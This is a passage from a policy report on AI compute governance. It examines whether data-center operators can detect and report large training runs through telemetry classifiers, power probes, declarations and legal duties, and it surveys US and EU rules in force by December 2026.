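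A lab could also stay below a threshold at each operator by splitting a model's training between two companies. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that operators estimate the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. A customer that runs 40,000 H100s for 45 days reaches only about half of a 10^26-operation threshold, but at that speed it would reach the full threshold in under 90 days, so a regulator would have reason to ask where the training continued. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about such customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Operators with confidentiality terms like CoreWeave's would need the customer's consent or a new law to do this.

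## Telling training apart from other work

An operator that knows how much computing a customer used still doesn't know what the customer used it for. Workload classification means attempting to infer from measurements what kind of work a machine was doing. If this were reliable, an operator wouldn't need to see any code or data to report how much of a cluster's computing went into training.

Heim and colleagues first separate AI work from other work, because graphics and scientific programs also use AI chips. They then divide AI work by stage of the model lifecycle. A report to a government would probably need four categories.

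| Category | What belongs in it | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The longest stage of training, on a very large dataset | Many chips working in step for weeks, with little outside traffic |
| Later training | Fine-tuning on smaller datasets, and reinforcement learning | Similar training steps on fewer chips or for less time, often mixed with text generation |
| Running a model | Answering users, testing a model, generating data | Forward passes only, with a load that follows demand |
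| Non-AI work | Simulations, graphics and so on | Varies with the program |

Heim and colleagues also list a design stage, in which engineers try out ideas. Much of this stage is small training runs and tests, so a sensor would register it as one of the other kinds of AI work.

Most published research is only about detecting whether a chip is training. To separate pretraining from later training, an operator would have to look at how many chips a job used and for how long.

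### The early result from MIT

In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers with 95% accuracy. The classifiers used data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with two Nvidia V100 chips in each node. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 jobs that trained common neural networks for images, language and graphs. The records contain seven readings for each chip, including power, temperature and memory use.

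The challenge was to use about a minute of readings to identify which of 26 network designs a job was training. Tang and colleagues' best classifier was right 93% of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to just over 95% by summarizing the whole job instead of a single minute.

All the jobs in the challenge were training jobs. The 95% result therefore shows that different training programs leave different patterns, but the challenge did not test whether a classifier can tell training from running a model.

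Heim and colleagues gave three reasons why the result might not carry over to frontier clusters:

- The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than customers' would be.
- The experiments covered only a few types and sizes of hardware.
- Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

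The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 chip records. Weiss and colleagues split these records into a training set and a test set, apparently without keeping each job's records in the same set. A classifier could then have scored well partly by matching test records to jobs in the training set.

### Nine readings a second

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be told apart from other work. They ran 1,404 jobs, of which 867 were training, 352 ran finished models and 185 did something else, such as physics simulations, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. The hardware included nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, with at most eight chips in a node.

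Once a second, their program took nine NVML readings from each chip: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the chip. The classifier then worked in three steps:

1. It cut the readings into overlapping windows of 30 seconds.
2. For each window it calculated 166 features, such as the average power, how much the power varied and whether it rose and fell regularly.
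3. A random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each cast a vote, labeled the window as training or not.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly labeled 3.06% of other work as training (its false-positive rate). Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from each run together when they split the data, so the classifier wasn't tested on runs it had already seen.

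Training should differ measurably from other work because the backward pass roughly triples the calculation per token. But a simple rule based on how heavily the chip is used would fail. Rahman and Tajdari measured calculations per byte of memory traffic in 286 configurations that involved no training, and about 35% fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore also needs patterns over time.

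The method seems to work on new chips if the classifier was trained on data from a good variety of chips. A classifier trained on data from eight of the nine GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, but classifiers trained on data from a single consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data center chips.

### A probe on the power cable

Whoever runs the machine could alter the software that NVML readings pass through. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured from outside the chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026). They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

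The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 AI models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work (including an idle chip). A classifier sorted recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update. Memory speed probably limits this step more than arithmetic does, so the chip draws less current for a moment.

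The probe could be much simpler than the one in the experiment. Accuracy hardly fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256 measurements, or about 39,000 a second.

But they set up the experiment so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. On a large cluster, a five-second recording may be too short to contain one. The training steps that Alibaba Cloud's engineers observed on their network typically lasted about 30 seconds, so most five-second recordings would fall between updates. The classifier might still recognize the backward pass, and an inspector could record for longer, but a new test would be needed to show whether either works.

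Both studies also included training that the researchers had deliberately disguised. Detection was less reliable in the hardest of those cases.

### Checking work against a declaration

Heim and colleagues suggest that operators also ask customers to declare what they are running, compare the declarations with the classifier's results, and investigate where the classifier's result is uncertain.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a version of this in November, also with a current probe on an H200. The monitor learns only what the declared work looks like, in this case reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, and raises an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

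An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work, so an official would still have to find out what the work was.

The method also depends on good recordings of everything the lab is allowed to do. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. When the recordings were short and came from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Faulty recordings can also make the monitor miss training, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters. A lab that serves many models and changes them often would have far more to declare and record.

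Kimpson also reran two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled every window of prompt reading as training, while the other made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows. Prompt reading resembles training because the model processes many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. When the model generates an answer, the chip mostly waits for data from memory. Some companies use separate chips for reading prompts, and a classifier with this weakness could label those chips as training all day.

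### A meter for the whole site

A single meter would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a program that looks for the regular rise and fall that training causes in a site's total power, and tracks gradual changes in the rhythm. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

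The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so operators' usual power logs would not be enough.

The simulated training had between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second, and the program searches only slightly beyond that range, so it might miss a job with a slower rhythm. It can also mistake other regular work for training, such as a model processing a large batch of prompts at a steady pace. The simulated site ran one dominant job, either training or inference, alongside small ones, whereas a campus like Abilene could have several large jobs of both kinds behind the same meter.

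### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Let p be the share of jobs that are training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies Rahman and Tajdari's rates (r = 98.9% and f = 3.06%) to 1,000 jobs.

| Training jobs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
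|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| 32 | 31.6 | 29.6 | 52% |
| 500 | 494.5 | 15.3 | 97% |

If there were 10 training jobs, about three quarters of the alarms would be for jobs that weren't training, but the same classifier would be right in almost all of its alarms if there were 500.

The middle row is close to one real cluster. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyzes two clusters, Seren and Kalos. On Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of GPU time. On Seren, the figures were 0.9% and 69.5%. Most jobs on both clusters were model tests, which typically needed fewer than four GPUs, while pretraining jobs often needed more than 100.

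An official should therefore count chip hours instead of jobs, or look only at large jobs. If 94% of chip hours are training and the error rates stay the same, 99.8% of the hours the classifier labels as training are labeled correctly. Heim and colleagues also recommend ignoring small jobs from the start. On a lab-managed cluster, though, the operator would first have to work out from network traffic which chips are running the same job.

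Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to 30-second windows, so using them for whole jobs is a simplification. A day contains 2,880 such windows, and a chip that only answered users would be mislabeled about 88 times a day. If these errors were random, an operator could remove nearly all of them by using the majority label across windows. But if one kind of work closely resembles training, as prompt reading did for one of the classifiers Kimpson tested, most of its windows will be mislabeled and a longer record won't help.

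On a dedicated cluster, a single alarm often adds little information. OpenAI, for example, is already known to train models at Abilene. A government would learn more from the share of computing time used for training, which a classifier can estimate well when the share is large. If training took up 60% of chip hours, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would report about 61%. If it took up 2%, the classifier would report about 5%, because most of its positive labels would be errors. An operator could correct for these errors, but it would first have to measure the classifier's error rates on its own cluster.

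### Who could run a classifier on a lab-managed cluster

Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer that controls its own programs but not the host operating system. That fairly describes a lab on an operator-managed cluster, where the operator could run the monitoring program itself if its contract allowed this. On bare metal, the lab controls the host operating system too and could alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari also consider a company that controls all the software, but in that case they assume special hardware protects the readings from tampering.

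The 98.2% result therefore doesn't apply to a bare-metal cluster unless someone secures the readings. Readings from the operator's management controllers might work as well, but Rahman and Tajdari didn't test their classifier on them.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores how an inspector who trusts neither the server nor the chip could use timing and memory behavior to estimate whether the chip is really computing. Saleh K. presents these measurements as an addition to other safeguards.

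A current probe works without the lab's software, but someone must have physical access to the hardware. The operator's technicians have that access because they repair the servers, so probes are technically a better fit than NVML for lab-managed clusters. However, under a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, the operator probably couldn't install probes on its own initiative. If a government didn't trust the operator either, it would need its own probes and, as Gargiulo and Kulp expect, probably a continuous presence at the site.

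The amount of data would also be a problem. At ten million readings a second and two bytes per reading, 100,000 probes would produce two terabytes a second. At the reduced rate of 39,000 readings a second, they would produce about eight gigabytes a second, which is manageable. Each probe could also analyze its own data and send only the result.

The probe would also need a new design for many clusters. The H200 in the experiments was a plug-in card with its own power cable. Nvidia's GB200 chips, which Abilene uses, share a board with other processors, so engineers would have to find another place to measure the current.

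### Thousands of chips and mixed work

None of the experiments with real chips used a cluster as large as the ones governments care about. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, while Gargiulo and Kulp used one, as did Kimpson. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra.

Large jobs may be easier to recognize because their chips have to exchange data constantly. Rahman and Tajdari expect this, and their classifier did very well on jobs with several chips. But large jobs also have more failures, restarts and waiting, and more chips can mean more false alarms. Kimpson reports one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 separate monitors would raise more than 11,000 an hour. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and a sensible system would combine the chips' results, but nobody has shown how well combining them works.

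Rahman and Tajdari also didn't test inference on a system that serves many users at once, as a lab's systems do. They tested only Nvidia chips, so their results may not hold for Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses for some of its work.

Real clusters also run several kinds of work side by side. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 chips that a single research project used exclusively. Its designers planned for two or three large training jobs at a time, each on about 256 chips, and for data generation on up to the whole cluster. As the project went on, medium-sized jobs took up a larger share of the computing time. An operator that set its minimum size for a "large" job at the beginning might have missed much of the later training.

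### When training looks like running a model

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to classify because the job spends much of its time generating text. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) measured the first 60 steps of a job on a 32-billion-parameter model and found that generating text took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were longer. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that it took more than 70% when the model learned tasks with many rounds of action and feedback.

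When a chip generates text during training, it does the same kind of work as when it answers users. If the chip switches between generating text and updating the model, a classifier with 30-second windows might label it as running a model, then as training, then as running a model again. Each label would be correct for its window, but an official who added up only the windows labeled as training could miss more than half of the training job.

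When generation and training run on separate chips, as in the systems *ReFlow* (2026) describes, the generating chips never do a backward pass. Even a perfect classifier would therefore label them as running a model, rather than training one, for the entire job. In *CTRL* (2026), both run on the same chip.

Gao and colleagues' system generates training text on chips that are also serving users, because the serving chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average in the team's measurements. One of these chips might generate a reply to a customer and training text for a different model at almost the same time.

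Network records could help an operator recognize reinforcement learning. After each update, the new parameters have to reach the chips that generate text. A model that only serves users doesn't need such frequent transfers, so an operator that saw one group of chips regularly sending parameters to another could suspect that both belonged to a reinforcement learning job. But labs can make the transfers small. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the values didn't change between updates, so their system sends only the ones that did.

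Ansari warns that as training and running a model become more alike, the distinction between them may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. This is already a practical problem for reinforcement learning.

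## Whether an operator's view is enough for meaningful reporting

A classifier that mistakes reinforcement learning for user traffic is little help to an official who needs a compute total for one model. It may still be good enough for an official who only wants to know which companies train very large models at all. So the value of an operator's report depends on what the government needs to know. A report is meaningful if it passes three tests:

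- It answers a question the authority has.
- An official can check it against a source that the reporting company doesn't control.
- Its errors are tolerable for the decision the authority will base on it.

How much error is tolerable depends on the response to a report. An official can accept many false alarms if each leads to a phone call to the lab, but even one may be too many if it leads to a court order that stops a cluster.

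### Nine items an operator might report

The table applies the tests to a bare-metal cluster that a lab rents from an outside operator.

| Item | Question it would answer | How an official could check it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Who controls this computing? | Contracts, payments, company registers | Small, unless the customer rents for someone else |
| Location | Which country's laws apply? | A visit or satellite images | Very small |
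| Chip count | Could this customer train a very large model? | Delivery records, inventories, electricity use | Small |
| Hours used | How much computing did the customer do? | Repair tickets, power readings | Small for hours available, a factor of two or more for operations |
| Large training run | Has a run started that the law covers? | Power and network records, the lab's scheduler | Moderate, but large for reinforcement learning |
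| Model's identity | Which model does the run belong to? | The lab's records | The operator would be guessing or repeating the lab |
| Capabilities | Could the model do serious harm? | Independent tests of the model | The same |
| Safety testing | Did the lab test the model first? | The lab's test records, or new tests | The same |
| Internal use | Is the lab using a model it hasn't released? | The lab's access logs | Large |

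The name of an operator's customer may not reveal which lab uses the cluster. Crusoe's tenant at Abilene is Oracle, so a law that required Crusoe to name its customer might not reveal OpenAI's involvement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed American rule for cloud companies with foreign customers, addressed the related problem of hidden ownership. It defined a beneficial owner as a person who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. That definition would reveal who is behind a shell company, but not necessarily who uses the computing that a customer passes on.

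An operator's report on the model's identity, capabilities or safety testing would fail the second test even if it were correct. Oracle, for example, may know that GPT-6 Astra trained at Abilene only because OpenAI said so. In that case, an official could not use Oracle's statement to check OpenAI's account independently.

Internal use is when a lab's own staff and software use a model that the public can't. An operator might notice that chips are running a model while little data leaves the cluster. But testing a model or generating training data would produce the same pattern, and employees who log in from outside might look like ordinary users.

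### The case for operator reporting

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for giving operators a part in regulation. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Operators already keep useful records.
2. These records limit how much computing a customer can have done, and indicate what it was for.
3. Operators are independent enough of the labs to serve as a check on them.
4. The law can allow or require operators to disclose the records.

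Heim and colleagues want this to complement the rules for developers, not replace them. They treat record keeping and reporting as separate duties. They think that in many cases an operator should keep the records itself and hand them over only when existing law requires it, for example in response to a warrant. Regular reports might be appropriate for a customer's very large training runs.

### Records that operators already keep

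Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that cloud companies bill by the chip hour and can convert chip hours into a number of operations. They propose that operators identify large customers, as banks do, with a reporting threshold based on total operations. Ansari considers billing records and similar data the most immediately available way to monitor computing.

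This describes an ordinary cloud better than a dedicated cluster. Ordinary cloud customers pay for what they use, so their bills show how much they used. On a dedicated cluster, the lab usually pays for its reserved chips whether or not it uses them, so the bill could be the same for a month of nonstop training as for an idle month. The operator may also have promised not to collect the more detailed logs.

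The reservation is still a good measure of capacity, and electricity and repair records can distinguish a working cluster from an idle one. To answer other questions, a government would have to order operators to collect and keep more data. Heim and colleagues mention precedents in other industries, noting that airlines must keep records on their passengers and that some governments require communication companies to retain data on customers' activities for a set time.

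### What the records prove about training

A limit based on the number of chips is least informative about the largest labs, because a site like Abilene could cross 10^26 operations many times in any quarter. Records that indicate how the chips are used are also inconclusive, because classifiers can mislabel reinforcement learning and nobody has tested them on clusters of this size.

The limit is more useful for finding companies that the government doesn't already know about. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s at typical utilization. If every operator listed its customers above some lower number of chips, officials could rule out everyone else and focus on a short list. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that operators add up each customer's chip hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold. The operator wouldn't have to look at any code or data.

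To catch customers that split their work among several operators, someone would have to combine the lists. A government agency could do this more easily than the operators, which compete with one another.

For a lab already on the list, the operator's records are mainly useful for checking what the lab says about itself. They can contradict a claim that a cluster was idle or much smaller than it is, but they can rarely establish how much computing went into one model.

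### Operators that depend on their customers

CoreWeave announced in March 2025 that it would issue $350 million of its stock to OpenAI, alongside a computing contract worth up to $11.9 billion. Both ties make OpenAI an awkward subject for CoreWeave to report on, but the contract is probably the stronger one. It was worth up to 34 times as much as the stock, and OpenAI could give its next order to another operator. An operator in that position has a strong reason to interpret a reporting duty as narrowly as it legally can.

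Such ties are common. OpenAI has also invested in SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's Milam County site. Heim and colleagues note that many prominent AI companies either run data centers on this scale or have strategic partnerships with companies that do, such as OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Because these operators also compete with their customers, a lab might fear that they would use a reporting duty as an excuse to study its work.

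Heim and colleagues compare operators with banks, which also depend on their customers but are legally required to check on them. A similar duty could work for operators if false reports carried heavy penalties and inspectors periodically looked at the underlying records.

An operator's dependence on its customer also matters less for some facts than for others. At Abilene, Nvidia should know how many chips it supplied, Oracle has the inventory and Crusoe has the electricity readings. To hide 10,000 chips, several companies with different owners would have to falsify records that they also use for billing and accounting. But if the law required Oracle to say whether a job was "probably" training, Oracle could give its customer the benefit of the doubt without falsifying anything. Governments should therefore ask operators for counts and readings, and have someone else make the judgments.

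None of this helps when the lab and the operator are one company, as at Meta's own sites. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply there, so that a technology company can't escape them by calling its use "internal". Egan and Heim thought this might be desirable but left it to further research. Extending the duties closes that loophole, but it doesn't add a second source to check the company's reports against. The electricity utility and the chip supplier would come closest, but neither can see the jobs running on the cluster.

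### Whether the law can require disclosure

Contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI rule out most voluntary reports, but a statute can override such contracts. Privacy laws are a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar rules protect individuals' data and usually place fewer limits on data about companies.

In the United States, the Constitution is the more serious limit. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines whether a reporting law could be challenged for forcing operators to carry out unreasonable searches, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits, or for forcing them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts.

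Courts have generally held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect information a person voluntarily gives to a third party. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied this rule to the phone numbers a customer dials, because the phone company records them for its own business. The Court distinguished these numbers from the contents of the calls. By analogy, Lu expects little protection for records of how much computing a customer bought and used, but considerable protection for files the customer has encrypted.

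A duty to search also raises a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment limits the government, but a private company that searches on the government's behalf can become its agent. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court distinguished between a law that makes Google report child abuse images it knows about and one that would make it scan customers' files for them. Lu concludes that operators would probably not become government agents by reporting training runs they already know about. They might if they had to inspect training data they don't currently inspect.

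The operator of a bare-metal cluster may not know about any of the training runs on it. If operators had to report only what they knew, they would also have a reason to monitor as little as possible. A law could avoid this by listing the readings that every operator must take from its own meters and switches. These readings are more like a record of dialed phone numbers than the contents of a call, though a court might disagree if very detailed network records revealed enough about a lab's methods.

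The First Amendment objection depends on what operators have to report. Under the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, the government may require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks that a requirement to report the date of a training run and how much computing it used would pass. Courts might apply a stricter test if operators had to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because operators can't be certain and would be giving an opinion.

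Lu argues that requiring operators to build a way around customers' encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and an operator that advertises privacy would have to write code that undermines its own promises. Other scholars reply that code that only performs a function isn't speech. The issue arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into a shooter's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question.

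Many of Lu's precedents concern individuals' phones, emails and files, so a court could reason differently about a company that rents a data center. If Lu is right, though, the Constitution would give the most protection to the information that operators have the most trouble getting. An operator can count chips and hours, and a law can probably require it to report them. But it can't read encrypted training data or judge a model's capabilities, and a law requiring it to do so would be open to challenge. Lu acknowledges that the facts that are easy to measure aren't the ones most closely related to risk.

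### An undeclared run when only the operator reports

A government could organize reporting in at least three ways. It could rely on the operator's reports alone, have the lab declare its work and the operator corroborate it, or use attested hardware or its own sensors.

Suppose a law requires labs to notify the government before they train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A lab rents 50,000 H100s on bare metal and runs all the software itself. On March 1 it starts a training run on 40,000 of the H100s without telling anyone. At 34% utilization with 16-bit numbers, the run will cross the threshold after 86 days, around May 26.

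If only the operator reports, and does so quarterly, the first report arrives in April. It lists the customer, the site, 50,000 chips and the hours they were available. An official can calculate from this that the lab did at most 3.8 × 10^26 operations between January and March. But that maximum would have been the same if the lab had only served users, so the report gives no reason to suspect a new run. The next report arrives in July, more than a month after the run crossed the threshold.

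The operator could do better if the law also required it to keep network records and report any very large job within a week. It would probably find some 40,000 chips exchanging data in a regular pattern, and could alert the authority by mid-March. An official would then have a good reason to call the lab. The lab might answer that the job was an experiment that would stop well below the threshold, and the operator couldn't contradict this until the job had run for much longer.

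### The same run when the lab has to declare its work

Now suppose the lab must send the authority a signed monthly list of its large jobs, with their dates, chip counts and purposes. The operator separately sends its own records. Officials compare the two, so the operator doesn't have to decide what the lab was doing.

To hide the run, the lab would have to make a specific false claim, such as that the 40,000 chips were answering users in March. But the operator's records might show the same load day and night, little outbound traffic, and moments when a fault in one node made power fall across all 40,000 chips. The official could then pick a day and ask for that day's scheduler log. The lab would have to forge a log that matched repair tickets it doesn't control and may not have seen in full.

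A false declaration would also be an offense in itself, so the authority could act without first proving how many operations the run had used. Kimpson's experiment suggests that such comparisons are feasible, at least on a single chip.

The lab could still tell a lie that is harder to detect. It might declare that the chips were generating text for reinforcement learning, which also involves a steady load and regular transfers. Or it might declare the run but report its size as 9 × 10^25 operations, which is close enough to the truth that the operator couldn't disprove it from its records. The comparison would expose a hidden run more reliably than a slightly understated one. The comparison would also require detailed power and network records, which some contracts may currently forbid the operator to collect.

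The operator must also report from its own records. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition asked that cloud companies be allowed to meet a proposed reporting duty by relying on customers' certifications about their AI models. That is reasonable for a model's capabilities, because the operator has no better information. But if operators could also rely on certifications for chip counts or the size of a job, the authority would receive the lab's claims from both the lab and the operator, with no independent check on them.

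### The same run when the authority measures for itself

An authority with its own sensors wouldn't have to trust the lab or the operator, and wouldn't need a sensor on every chip. The undeclared run uses 80% of the cluster. If inspectors put current probes on ten chips chosen at random, the chance all ten miss the run is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the current in all ten rose and fell together, that would also suggest a single large job. A run on 5% of the chips would be harder to find. Inspectors would need about 60 probes for a 95% chance of including one of its chips.

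Using probes works only if they recognize training reliably and the lab can't steer its work away from them. If the lab learned where the probes were, its scheduler could avoid the chips being probed, so inspectors would have to keep the positions secret or move the probes.

Attested hardware could replace some of the inspectors. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks over a chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another design, a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect physically, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

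With usage allowances, the lab in the example couldn't have finished its run without asking for more. But the 50,000 chips it rents have no such blocks, and this kind of metering still needs years of research. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic rules while operators cooperate, and developing the enclosed designs for cases that need more assurance. The hardware wouldn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find.

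For rented clusters, the best of these arrangements with today's equipment is for the lab to make a declaration and the operator to corroborate it. The operator supplies the facts it can measure, and the lab is responsible for the rest. If the lab in the example owned the building and the chips, no outside operator could contradict its declaration, so the authority would need its own sensors or trusted hardware much sooner.

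### Duties on operators in December 2026

None of the American and European measures in the table makes operators report the training runs of domestic labs.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Items it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | In force | Data centers must check customers' ownership and may need a license to serve some of them | Customer, location, computing capacity, sometimes use |
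| US rule on chip exports to China, January 2026 | License condition | Recipients must screen remote users | Customer |
| US proposal on foreign cloud customers, January 2024 | Not finalized | Cloud companies would identify foreign customers and report some of their training runs | Customer, training run, capabilities |
| US proposal on models and clusters, September 2024 | Not finalized, and President Trump revoked the order behind it | Developers and owners of large clusters would report every quarter | Large runs, cluster capacity, plans |
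| EU AI Act | In force | Developers have duties for the largest models | Training compute, risks, serious incidents |

The newest measure is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had taken the view since 2009 that its export rules did not apply to cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that would have needed a license to be shipped to China. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the shipment limits this way, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

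Companies now need a license to supply or use advanced chips for a data center if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, counted across data centers that work as one. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it uses. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. In 90 days at 34% utilization, that many H100s could do about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of 10^26.

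The rule depends mostly on the customer, the location and the number of chips, which are the facts operators know best. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products. To rely on the exemption, an operator has to know what its customer runs. An operator with only power and network readings would have trouble establishing this and would probably have to take the customer's word for it.

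Data centers that were already providing such services have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, and the bureau is accepting comments until January 19. A separate January 2026 rule in the Federal Register permits certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its customers and prevents unauthorized remote access.

The January 2024 proposal came closest to the operator reporting that Heim and colleagues have in mind. According to Lu, it would have required cloud companies to report when a foreign customer was training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, and to include the customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details. The draft left open how anyone would determine whether a model had those capabilities. AGORA's copy, from March 2025, lists the proposal as not enacted, and neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal seems to have followed.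 Its provisions on training runs came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. The identity checks may have a better chance of returning because they came from an earlier order, issued in Trump's first term.

The September 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have covered American companies too. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), also a law firm's summary, it kept the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Companies would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months. An operator could have supplied the cluster figures from its inventory, but only the lab could have supplied its training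 plans. AGORA listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024, two months before the order behind it was revoked.

Besides notifying the European Commission, developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report figures such as electricity and water use every year. An official could use these figures to estimate a site's size, but not to learn what its customers do there. Ansari found in 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies to report their own compute figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.
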